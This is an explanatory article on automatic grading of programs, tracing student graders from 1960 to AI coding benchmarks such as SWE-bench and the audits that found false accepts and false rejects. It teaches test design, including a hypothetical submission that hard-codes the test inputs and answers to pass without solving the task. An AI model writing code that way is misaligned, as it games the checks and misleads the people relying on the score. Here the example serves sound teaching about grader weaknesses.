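# Automatic grading of programs: from student assignments to AI-written code

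## What an automatic grader does

Automatic grading of programs uses software to score computer code. Universities have marked student assignments this way since about 1960, and AI companies now use much the same methods to measure how well their models write code. "Grader" means the whole procedure that turns a piece of work into a score, including any steps done by a person or a language model.

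The earliest published example is a grader at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, which Hollingsworth (1960) described in *Automatic Graders for Programming Classes*. It ran on the IBM 650, a computer that read its programs from punched cards. Hollingsworth first tried it on a class of twenty students, and the machine processed their first twenty programs in five minutes. Grading took about an eighth of the computer time needed when students ran their own programs, and probably less than a third of the staff time. Eighty students took the course in the spring of 1960, and Hollingsworth expected more than 120 the next year. He thought Rensselaer could not have handled these numbers without the grader.

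The grader loaded a student's compiled program from a deck of cards, put input data in place, ran the program and compared the output with an expected value. If the two differed, it stopped and punched a card identifying the error, according to the blog post *Spelunking CACM, vol. 3 (1960)* (2021). Hollingsworth called it a "most serious question" how well the students learned. After fifteen months of experience, he thought they learned at least as well as students had in the old laboratory groups of four or five, though they were clumsier at operating the machine.

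Stanford University began using grading programs in 1961. Forsythe and Wirth (1965), in *Automatic Grading Programs*, printed the code of two of them, written in the programming language Algol. One, GRADER2, marked a beginners' exercise. Given two lists of numbers, A and B, the student's program had to find the largest number in A and then multiply two polynomials whose coefficients were A and B. If A is (1, 2) and B is (3, 4), the maximum is 2 and the product is

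(1 + 2t)(3 + 4t) = 3 + 10t + 8t²,

so the program should return 2 and the list (3, 10, 8).

The student's program called GRADER2 twice. On the first call, GRADER2 generated random data, printed them and worked out the answers. The student's statements then ran, and the second call compared the two sets of answers. GRADER2 did this for two sets of data and gave a point for each correct maximum and each correct product, for a score out of four. The data depended partly on the student's number and the time of day, so that nobody could reuse answers from an earlier run. Forsythe and Wirth doubted that this precaution was worth the trouble.

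Their other grader was for more advanced students, who had to write a procedure that finds where a function changes sign. The grader started from 100 points and went through twelve test problems, deducting five points for a wrong root, five for evaluating the function too many times, three for altering the search limits and ten for failing to finish within 100 milliseconds. Several test functions behaved wildly, to catch careless programmers. Forsythe and Wirth suggested that a machine might grade more objectively than a person, given "its notable lack of prejudice and its inability to become bored".

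### The parts of a grader

GRADER2 has the five parts that every grader needs: a specification, a submission, a source of evidence, a rule that turns the evidence into a score, and a use for the score.

The specification states what the program must do. Stanford's beginners got theirs as prose and a formula, but it can also consist of worked examples or statements in formal logic. The submission is the program, or change to a program, that the grader scores. It can come from a student, a professional or an AI system.

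An automatic grader can gather evidence about a program by running it, inspecting its code or proving it correct. GRADER2 ran the program and checked the results, which is called dynamic analysis. Static analysis examines the code without running it, for instance to check that a function contains a loop or that the variables have meaningful names. A proof is a mathematical argument that the program meets its specification on every permitted input, whereas GRADER2's two successful runs covered only two inputs.

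A program's grade can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the test results. *A Web-based Automatic Program Grader* (Colton, Fife and Thompson) describes a 1969 scheme at the University of Sydney that ran each program on two sets of data. It gave one point each for compiling, running to the end, getting the first set right, getting the second set right and finishing quickly. Kassandra, a grader from the early 1990s, also used two test cases but gave credit only if both answers were correct. A fast program that gets one of the two cases right would earn four points out of five under the Sydney rule and none under Kassandra's.

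People use the score for formative or summative assessment. Formative assessment helps the student improve. For example, the grader reports that a sorting function fails on an empty list, and the student fixes it and tries again. Summative assessment measures what the student has learned, as when a teacher runs the tests on that function once, after the deadline, and records the mark. GRADER2 served both purposes by punching a card for the "grade book" and printing a request that anyone with fewer than four points submit a revised program later.

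Messer, Brown and colleagues (2023) found in *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* that teachers typically let students see every test when the work is formative, and hide some or all of them when it is summative. Hidden tests make it harder for a student to write a program that just returns the expected answers.

### Wrong grades and misleading ones

A false accept is a wrong submission that the grader passes. GRADER2's published code can produce one because it makes every number in list A positive. A program that starts its search for the maximum at zero will therefore always get full marks, even though it gives the wrong answer for a list of negative numbers.

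A false reject is a correct submission that the grader fails. Two correct programs can add up the same products in different orders and get slightly different answers, because computers round decimals. GRADER2 would have failed some correct programs if it had required answers to match exactly, so Forsythe and Wirth allowed a difference of 0.0001.

Reliability is how consistently repeated grading of the same work gives the same score. Human graders are inconsistent, and automatic graders that test with random data can be too. Suppose a student's program multiplies the polynomials correctly but skips the last number in list A when it searches for the maximum. GRADER2 catches the mistake only if that last number happens to be the largest. Its first list has six numbers and its second has five, so it misses the mistake with probability 5/6 × 4/5, and the program gets four points on two-thirds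 of runs and fewer on the rest. Fixed tests remove that source of variation, but the score then depends on who chose the tests. Messer and colleagues describe an experiment that graded a set of deliberately faulty programs with many different test suites, and the grades varied significantly between suites.

Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. If a student's function uses a loop to return the right Fibonacci numbers, it deserves full marks for its output, but those marks are not evidence that the student understands recursion. Colton and colleagues encountered a broader problem at Brigham Young University Hawaii, where some students completed the automatically graded exercises but could not perform on quizzes and tests in class. Tutors reported that the students had been helping one another, which the rules forbade. Even if the grades were accurate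 for the programs, they could mislead teachers about the students' abilities. The department eventually allowed joint work on the exercises and moved a large share of the final grade to tests in class.

### What most tools measure

The review by Messer and colleagues is the best guide to what these tools grade in practice. It covers 121 papers published from 2017 to 2021, chosen from 1,490 records found in three databases. The reviewers sorted the tools by which of four qualities of a program they grade. Correctness is whether the program does what the assignment asks, maintainability is how well its structure would accommodate later changes, readability is how easily another person can follow it, and documentation is the comments and explanations that come with it.

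Most of the papers (66%) dealt only with correctness. About 36% of the tools graded only correctness and used only unit tests, which run a small part of a program on chosen inputs and check the results. Another 15% graded correctness and readability, 4% graded correctness and maintainability, and 6% graded all three.

Very few tools left out correctness. Four graded only readability. One, Testing Tutor, graded only maintainability, and it focused on the quality of students' tests. No tool was devoted to documentation. A grader for Visual Basic programs checked that each subroutine had a comment, but not whether the comment was any good.

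Unit tests are practical because they run fast enough for a class of hundreds to get results almost at once and resubmit, and 81% of the tools needed no human grader. But students usually have to match the function names and output format used in the tests. Messer and colleagues argue that this pushes teachers towards small, closed assignments, which give students little practice in designing a program or naming its parts.

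The review is a weaker guide to how accurate the tools are. Only 22 of them had been compared with human assessors, and the most common form of evaluation was student surveys, which cannot establish accuracy. The review period also ended before ChatGPT appeared, so its finding that 6% of correctness tools used machine learning does not show how many do now.

### The same parts in a test for coding agents

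A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to complete a task. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a common grader. One of the most influential is SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where software projects store their code and discuss changes to it.

Each task starts from an issue, usually a bug report or feature request, and the change that the project's developers accepted to resolve it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted changes that resolved an issue and edited the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each change and discarded any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

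The issue serves as the specification and averages 195 words. The model also receives the repository, which is the project's full code before the fix and averages 438,000 lines. The model submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. It cannot see the tests.

To grade a patch, the software restores the old version of the project, installs it, adds the developers' tests and applies the patch. If the patch does not fit the files, the software tries to repair its formatting and applies it again. Then it runs two kinds of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both times and serve as regression tests, which check that the patch has not broken something that used to work. The patch must pass every test, and a missing result counts as a failure.

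The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests. In about 60% of tasks, only one test directly checks whether the patch fixes the problem, and the rest check whether it breaks anything that already worked.

Jimenez and colleagues have names for the six results that a patch can produce once the software has managed to apply it:

| Tests for the fix | All regression tests pass | Some regression tests fail |
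|---|---|---|
| All pass | Resolved | Breaking resolved |
| Some pass | Partially resolved | Work in progress |
| None pass | No-op | Regression |

SWE-bench gives credit only for patches that it marks "resolved". A patch that passes nine of ten tests for the fix and breaks nothing scores the same as one that has no effect. Colton and colleagues also gave no partial credit, but they justified this on the grounds that students could see the test that had failed and resubmit before the deadline, which a model on SWE-bench cannot do.

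A model's overall score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. In the original experiments, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by software engineers. That month, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the score because models had seen some of the tasks in training and some tests rejected correct patches. It recommended that developers report results on SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, this benchmark is harder, and its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages.

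More depends on these scores than on a course mark. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies use them to promote new models and customers use them to choose tools. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI describes accurate measurement of its models' capabilities as important for decisions about deployment and safety. Yet SWE-bench, like most student graders, relies on tests. Its scores show whether patches pass those tests, but a patch that passes can still be hard to read or maintain.

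Some newer benchmarks measure more than correctness. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) combines tests of correctness with several measures of code quality, which are based on the practices already visible in each project's code.

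## Grading a program by running tests

A test suite is a set of inputs with checks on how a program behaves on them. Suppose the specification is "return the second-largest distinct value in a list", and a teacher writes three tests. The list [1, 2, 3] should give 2, [5, 1, 4] should give 4, and [2, 9, 7, 3] should give 7.

Three students submit programs that pass all the tests. Submission A removes duplicates, sorts the remaining values and returns the second-last one, which is correct. Submission B sorts the list and returns the second-last element without removing duplicates. Submission C contains a table of the three test inputs and their answers, and looks up the list it receives.

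The teacher then adds the list [3, 3, 1]. The right answer is 1, because the two 3s count as one value. B sorts the list into 1, 3, 3 and returns 3, while C finds no entry in its table, so only A passes. But if the teacher publishes the new test, C's author can add it to the table and pass again, and the teacher will need inputs that aren't in the table to catch the revised C.

### One run, step by step

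A test harness is the software that runs a test suite. In *Building a Computer Program Grader*, Colton, Fife and Winters (2005) explain how they built one, GradeBot, at Brigham Young University Hawaii. They wanted beginners to write more than the usual five or ten programs a semester. Their goal was about 50 small programs, too many for the teachers to mark by hand.

GradeBot first compiled the student's code, translating it into a form the computer could run. It turned on all compiler warnings and gave no credit to a program that did not compile cleanly.

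The next step is to isolate the program, in case it is faulty or malicious. GradeBot had its own Linux computer, but that did not protect GradeBot itself. A single line of C code can make a program start endless copies of itself, and one or two students found ways to crash the server. Many graders now run each submission in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. This can also stop a program from reading the expected answers.

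The harness then feeds in the inputs. For the task of finding the second-largest number, it would call the student's function with [1, 2, 3] and record the value it returns. GradeBot originally gave the program an input file and collected everything the program printed.

Some programs never finish, so GradeBot stopped any program still running after two seconds. One student's program printed 100,000 identical lines in that time, and GradeBot took an hour to email them to the student. After that, GradeBot sent back at most 2*n* + 10 lines when the correct output had *n* lines. Harnesses often limit memory too, because a program that keeps adding to a list can use up all the memory on the computer.

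A grader with a time limit can reject a correct program if the computer is busy. Near the end of the semester, impatient students submitted slow programs again and again, and GradeBot ran all the copies at once, which slowed it down for everyone. Colton and colleagues solved this by running only one program per student at a time.

GradeBot compared the student's output with the correct output character by character, so a program could fail because of one missing space. Students typically submitted each exercise about twenty times before they got it right. The comparison still let some wrong programs through. One exercise called for a program that asks the user for a number, reads it and prints the number plus one. A program that read the number before asking for it produced the same output file as a correct one. GradeBot later checked the exchange line by line while the program ran.

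Finally, the harness records a verdict. The judging software in some programming contests reports only a compilation error, a crash, a wrong answer or a right answer in the wrong format. GradeBot showed students the first input that their program got wrong, with the correct output beside their own. For the second-largest task, this would help B's author find the mistake, but C's author could just add that input and its correct output to the table.

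### Deciding what the right result is

The simplest method is to store the correct output for each input. GradeBot began this way, with files that the teachers wrote and checked by hand. This work was slow, so each exercise had few tests, and a student could discover all of them by failing them one at a time.

An assertion is a condition that must hold when the program runs, for example that the result for [3, 3, 1] equals 1. It can also require only that a result lies within a certain range, which is useful when several answers are acceptable.

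A third method is to run a reference solution, a program known or assumed to be correct, on random inputs and compare its results with the student's. GradeBot switched to this method and usually ran ten to thirty tests per submission. It also timed the reference solution, and if that took *t* seconds, it allowed the student's program 2*t* + 10 seconds. The method depends on the reference solution being right. If the teacher had made the same mistake as B's author, the grader would reject A.

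Random inputs catch C almost immediately, since its table will not contain them. They can easily miss B, which goes wrong only when the largest value appears more than once. Suppose the generator picks three whole numbers from 1 to *k*. There are *k*³ possible lists. To make one in which the largest value appears exactly twice, choose two different values, which can be done in *k*(*k* − 1)/2 ways, and then one of three positions for the smaller value. The probability of such a list is therefore

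3*k*(*k* − 1) / 2*k*³ = 3(*k* − 1) / 2*k*².

With numbers up to 1,000, one random list has a 0.15% chance of catching B, and thirty lists have only a 4% chance. With numbers up to 5, the chance is 24% for one list and more than 99.9% for thirty. A teacher can also combine fixed and random inputs. One GradeBot exercise used two fixed inputs followed by five random ones.

The last method is to check properties that every correct output must have. For the second-largest task, the result must be in the list, and exactly one distinct value in the list must be larger. These two properties identify the right answer without a reference solution. If the result only had to be in the list and smaller than the maximum, an incorrect program that returned the smallest value would pass. QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell, generates test inputs from a formal description of what a program should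 do and checks the program against the same description.

Checking properties is especially useful when a task has more than one right answer. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2018) describe an assignment in which students arrange numbers in a binary search tree, a branching structure with smaller values on the left and larger ones on the right. The assignment does not specify whether duplicates go left or right. Comparing each student's result with one stored tree would reject one of the two sensible choices, whereas checking the ordering would accept both.

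### Measuring the strength of a test suite

In *The Application of Mutation Testing to Enhance the Automated Assessment of Introductory Programming Assignments*, Clegg (2021) measured how much a student's mark depends on the choice of tests. Across many test suites, the marks for a given program had an average standard deviation of about 12%.

A common measure of a suite's strength is code coverage, the share of a program's lines or other elements that run during the tests. Here is submission A in the language Python:

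```
def second_largest(values):
    distinct = sorted(set(values))
    return distinct[-2]
```

The second line removes duplicates and sorts the rest, and the third returns the second item from the end. The single test [1, 2, 3] runs every line, so it achieves 100% coverage, even though B would pass it. Coverage shows which code the tests never reach, but not whether they would detect a mistake in the code they do reach. Dewey, Conrad and colleagues (2017) found that, for a real assignment from a second-year course, a computer-generated suite revealed significant defects that the teacher's suite had missed, although the two had similar coverage.

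Mutation analysis measures detection directly. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with a small fault, and runs the tests on them. The faulty copies are mutants, and the mutation score is the share that fail at least one test. Four mutants of A show how this works:

| Change to A | What the mutant returns | Tests that detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last item | The largest value | All four |
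| Take the third item from the end | The third-largest value, or an error | All four |
| Sort in descending order | The second-smallest value | [2, 9, 7, 3] and [3, 3, 1] |
| Keep duplicates | The same as B | [3, 3, 1] only |

The three original tests score 75%. The teacher can use the surviving mutant to find the missing test, [3, 3, 1], which raises the score to 100%. But even a perfect score does not protect against the revised C, whose author has seen the tests.

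Mutation analysis takes more work than measuring coverage. One of Clegg's tools generated 421 mutants for a single piece of student coursework. If the tests took two seconds to run, checking all the mutants would take 14 minutes. *Fast and Accurate Incremental Feedback for Students' Software Tests* reports that using only a selection of mutants gives a good approximation in much less time. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. In Clegg's data, these made up between 8% and 13% of mutants on average, depending on the tool, and Clegg had to remove them by hand.

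The method is useful only if planted faults resemble students' mistakes. Clegg checked this using 184 student versions of five pieces of Java code from an introductory course at the University of Sheffield. Each version failed at least one test. For 181 of them, every test that the student's version failed also detected at least one mutant. The other three failed every test because the students had left out the word "public", so the tests could not use their code.

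This is a fairly weak criterion, because a mutant and a student's program can fail the same test for different reasons. Clegg therefore also looked for sets of mutants that together failed exactly the same tests as a student's program. Clegg found such sets for 112 of the 184 programs (61%), including 36 of 38 programs for one piece of code but only 8 of 34 for another.

Clegg then drew random subsets of the tests and compared their mutation scores with the share of faulty student programs they detected. The average correlation was 0.58, and coverage correlated equally well. Mutation scores correlated most strongly for a set of separate calculations (0.80) and least strongly for code that read data from a file (0.29), where students made more complicated logical errors. For most of the code, the best method was to add tests until coverage reached 100%, and then add tests that detected more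 mutants. These results apply only to mistakes that the full set of tests could find, since Clegg left out programs that passed every test.

### Grading students on their own tests

Teachers can also grade tests that students write. *Teaching Software Testing* (Edwards, 2003) describes Web-CAT, a system for this at Virginia Tech. Students write a test before each new piece of code and submit the tests with the program.

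Web-CAT runs the student's tests on a reference solution, and any test that fails there is wrong. It then measures how much of the student's own code the tests cover, and uses a set of reference tests to look for missing cases. Other tools check the style of the code. Students can submit as often as they like before the deadline, but Web-CAT evaluates their programs only by the tests they have written, so they have to write more tests to find out more about their mistakes.

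Edwards tried the approach in a class of 59 students and reported 45% fewer bugs per thousand lines of code. *Web-CAT*, a thesis on the system, also found a significant drop when comparing students' programs with historical records. Differences between the classes could account for some of that improvement. According to Edwards and Pérez‐Quiñones (2009), 38 institutions were using the system, and Virginia Tech's server had processed about 265,000 submissions from 4,135 students.

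Coverage is a weak way to grade these tests. A student could submit B with the tests [1, 2, 3] and [5, 1, 4]. Both agree with the reference solution, and together they cover all of B's code, but they miss its mistake. *How do students test software units? (2021)* summarises a later study by Edwards of a data structures course that graded tests by coverage. Students' tests covered 95.4% of the branches in their code on average, but detected only 13.6% of the bugs. About 90% of the tests were the same, so students tended to miss the same things.

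Instructors can instead grade students' tests by how many faulty programs they reject. Perretta, DeOrio and colleagues point out in *On the Use of Mutation Analysis for Evaluating Student Test Suite Quality* that writing the faulty programs by hand is slow and prone to error. Running every student's tests on every other student's program avoids this, but is hard to do fairly. Mutants are easier to produce, though too many obscure ones can frustrate students. Prasad and Greenman prefer a few mutants that each represent a common misunderstanding of the problem.

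### How the choice of reference programs changes the result

A test that agrees with one reference solution can still be wrong. The task of finding the second-largest distinct value does not define a result for the list [4, 4], which has no such value. Suppose the teacher's program reports an error, and a student writes a test that requires one. The test passes on the teacher's program, but it would reject a correct submission that returns nothing. Wrenn and colleagues call such tests "over-zealous" because they require more than the specification does.

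Their remedy is to write several correct programs that differ wherever the specification leaves a choice. For [4, 4], one program would report an error and another would return nothing. A test that requires one of these behaviours fails on the program with the other, so the teacher can discard that test.

Wrenn and colleagues tried this on four assignments from an accelerated introductory course, with 38 to 91 submissions each. They graded the students' programs in three ways: with the teacher's tests alone, with those tests plus the student test suites that passed on one reference program, and with the teacher's tests plus only the student suites that passed on several. They wrote two to seven extra reference programs per assignment.

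| Assignment | Student suites accepted: one reference | Student suites accepted: several | Programs judged faulty: teacher's tests only | Programs judged faulty: one reference | Programs judged faulty: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocDiff (compares documents) | 90% | 81% | 34% | 98% | 46% |
| Nile (recommends items) | 28% | 0% | 35% | 97% | 35% |
| Filesystem (navigates folders) | 94% | 71% | 22% | 52% | 26% |
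| MapReduce (processes data) | 79% | 35% | 28% | 89% | 57% |

When the student tests were vetted against only one reference program, they rejected almost every program on three of the four assignments. Most of those rejections were mistakes caused by overly strict tests. The teacher's own tests, which Wrenn and colleagues had refined over several years and assumed were thorough, were too lenient. On MapReduce they passed 72% of the programs, but the better-vetted student tests found faults in two-fifths of those.

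These gaps also led to unfair marks for students' tests. If the teacher's suite has only the three original second-largest tests, B counts as correct. A student who adds [3, 3, 1] then seems to have rejected a correct program and loses marks for finding a real bug. On DocDiff, 63% of students detected at least one faulty program that the teacher's tests had missed.

Wrenn and colleagues recommend that teachers look into every case where a student's test rejects a program that the teacher's tests accept. If the specification supports the student's test, the teacher should add it to the suite. If not, the teacher should write another reference program that rules it out. This takes time and relies on the teacher's reading of the specification. The experiment also discarded a student's whole suite if any test in it failed on a reference program, which helps explain why no suites survived on Nile.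 Removing only the failing tests would have saved more suites.

The same technique can help students before they start coding. If B's author believes that duplicates count separately, a test that expects 3 for [3, 3, 1] will pass on B, and the misunderstanding will go unnoticed. In *Students can't test. Or can they?*, Wrenn describes a programming tool that runs students' tests on hidden correct and faulty programs as they write them. This test would immediately fail on the correct programs. Wrenn reports that the feedback greatly improved students' tests and sometimes their programs.

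SWE-bench also checks its tests against a single correct program, the developers' own patch. A test that depends on a detail of that patch not stated in the issue can reject an agent's patch that solves the problem another way.

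## How often the tests accept wrong code or reject right code

A benchmark score can be accurate even when many individual grades are wrong. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. If the tests pass 54 of the correct patches and 6 of the wrong ones, the score is the correct 60%, although 12 patches got the wrong grade. In practice, false accepts and false rejects rarely cancel exactly, and a change that reduces false accepts can add false rejects.

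An error rate also depends on its denominator. In this example, the 6 false accepts are 15% of the wrong patches but 10% of the patches that passed. The first figure shows how well the tests catch wrong patches, and the second shows how far a pass can be trusted.

### Wrong code that passes

HumanEval, a popular benchmark for AI-written code in 2023, has 164 short Python problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) showed that this was too few tests. One problem asks for a sorted list of the values that two lists have in common. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the values and then turned them into a set, which does not keep their order. The function passed all of HumanEval's tests but failed a new one in which both lists were [6, 8, 1].

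Liu and colleagues generated the new tests with a tool called EvalPlus. For each problem, it gives ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing inputs and asks for more demanding ones, which yields about 30. It then makes small random changes to these, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more. Some changes produce inputs that the problem doesn't allow, so Liu and colleagues wrote conditions for 83 of the problems, such as "*n* must be greater than 0", and the tool discards inputs that break them. Finally, it runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input and compares the results.

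The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem. Almost all of the 26 models scored lower on it. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of the 145 programs that had passed were wrong. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT now scored higher than it.

Liu and colleagues also found that 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong or too slow. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid, but it rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them for grading.

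Most of the extra tests were redundant. With only 16 selected tests per problem, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its score on the full set. The selection method mattered more than the number of tests. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on tests chosen to preserve code coverage and 82.9% on tests chosen to detect mutants (programs with planted mistakes). Tests chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes lowered its score to 78.7%, so real mistakes were a better guide for selecting tests than planted ones.

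The tests in SWE-bench, whose problems are much larger than HumanEval's, also miss mistakes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They added tests for code that the existing tests did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to reject those. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

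Some of those rejected patches may have been correct. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TestJack* that SWE-ABS takes its expected results from the developers' patch, so its tests can penalise choices that the issue leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. Their method starts from the task description. An AI agent lists the requirements, looks for one that the patch may violate and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then decides, from the description alone, whether the task requires the behaviour being tested.

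| Benchmark | Origin of the tests | Passing patches | Share found wrong | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Developers' own tests | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Developers' own tests, reviewed by people | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | Written by hand for the benchmark | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

The patches for the first two benchmarks all came from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while those for DeepSWE came from several. DeepSWE is a newer benchmark of 113 original tasks, and its creators wrote the tests to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. In one task, the agent has to let programmers assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. If *a* is [1, 2, 3], assigning *a* to its reverse should produce [3, 2, 1]. One patch overwrote items that it still needed to read, which would produce [1, 2, 1]. The patch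 still passed because the tests only assigned values from a separate list.

These percentages depend on how strictly the AI agents read the descriptions. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version of the audit that reused each new test on every other patch for the same task. It rejected 64% of the passing DeepSWE patches, but the full audit rejected only half of those patches. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to requirements that the descriptions merely imply.

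### Patches that pass the tests but not a review

A patch can pass every test even though the project's developers would reject it. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which are three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified.

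The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks. GPT-5 and four versions of Claude wrote the patches, each making one attempt per task. METR did not tell the reviewers whether a patch came from a person or an AI. For each patch, they chose to merge it (add it to the project) or request changes, and gave their main reason. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had already passed tests. It also asked them not to object to a patch for lacking new tests, which favoured the AI patches.

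Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get a scaled score of 50%.

On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. Without the scaling, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way because it rests on 47 patches, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

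The maintainers objected to patches for three main reasons. Some patches did not fix the issue or contained bugs. Others fixed it but broke something else in the project. The rest had poor code quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two kinds are false accepts, because a patch with poor code quality can still do everything the issue asks. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how often the tests pass code that doesn't work.

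The mix of objections changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Many more of Claude Opus 4's patches had poor code quality as their only fault, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse-quality code than the Claude models.

METR repeated the comparison, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, and the gap for AI patches was similar, so maintainers' fussiness over final details does not seem to explain the gap.

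An important limit of the study is that the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually get comments from a reviewer and revise their work. METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches, and thinks that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The study also used old issues from one benchmark, and reviewers might have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing over time, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

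### Right code that fails

OpenAI knew about overly strict tests when it created SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three reviewing each one. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One reviewer's serious objection was enough to flag a task, so the figure errs on the side of flagging too many. One task was to fix a scikit-learn function that ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, a patch had to produce a warning worded exactly like the developers' own, which they had agreed on while discussing their fix.

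OpenAI kept 500 tasks that had passed the screening, but many of these had faults too. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

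In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required the fix to be written in a particular way. In pylint-4551, for example, the task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs so that the diagrams show the types programmers have noted in their code. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. This name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that does the same job with a differently named function crashes the tests before they can check anything.

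Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking for things that the description left out. In the task sympy-18199, a function solves equations of the form *xⁿ* = *a* modulo *p*, where only the remainder after division by *p* matters. The reported bug is that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. But the developers' patch fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem in the description and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

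The July 2026 audit examined SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement five months earlier. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had these tasks reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents ran tests and inspected the project for each task, and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks being classed as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check them.

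Not all of these faults cause false rejects. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Some descriptions were also misleading. By then the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. A model can pass a broken task more easily if the tests are weak, and it can also guess a missing detail or remember it from training.

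The latest audit, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), covers every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It used two language models to check whether the tests for each task would accept every reasonable fix. The models were given the task description and tests, but not the developers' fix. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro as having tests that could reject a reasonable fix. In one case, a date-picking tool crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The issue only requires the crash to stop, but the test requires the tool to return the text "0-0-0".

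Aggarwal and Hu first checked this method on 206 tasks for which earlier evidence showed whether the tests were too strict. It caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. These were fairly clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones. None of the sound tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the suspect requirements in SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix. This time, 61% passed. But more patches will pass looser tests even if the originals weren't too strict. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. They therefore treat 61% as an upper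 limit on the share of patches that were correct. If that entire 61% were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still gives an older estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors.

### Why METR found so few false rejects

METR assumed in its calculation that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it asked maintainers to review 31 failed patches for 27 issues. It found that only one of the issues (3.7%) had valid patches that the tests had rejected, and correcting for this hardly changed its results.

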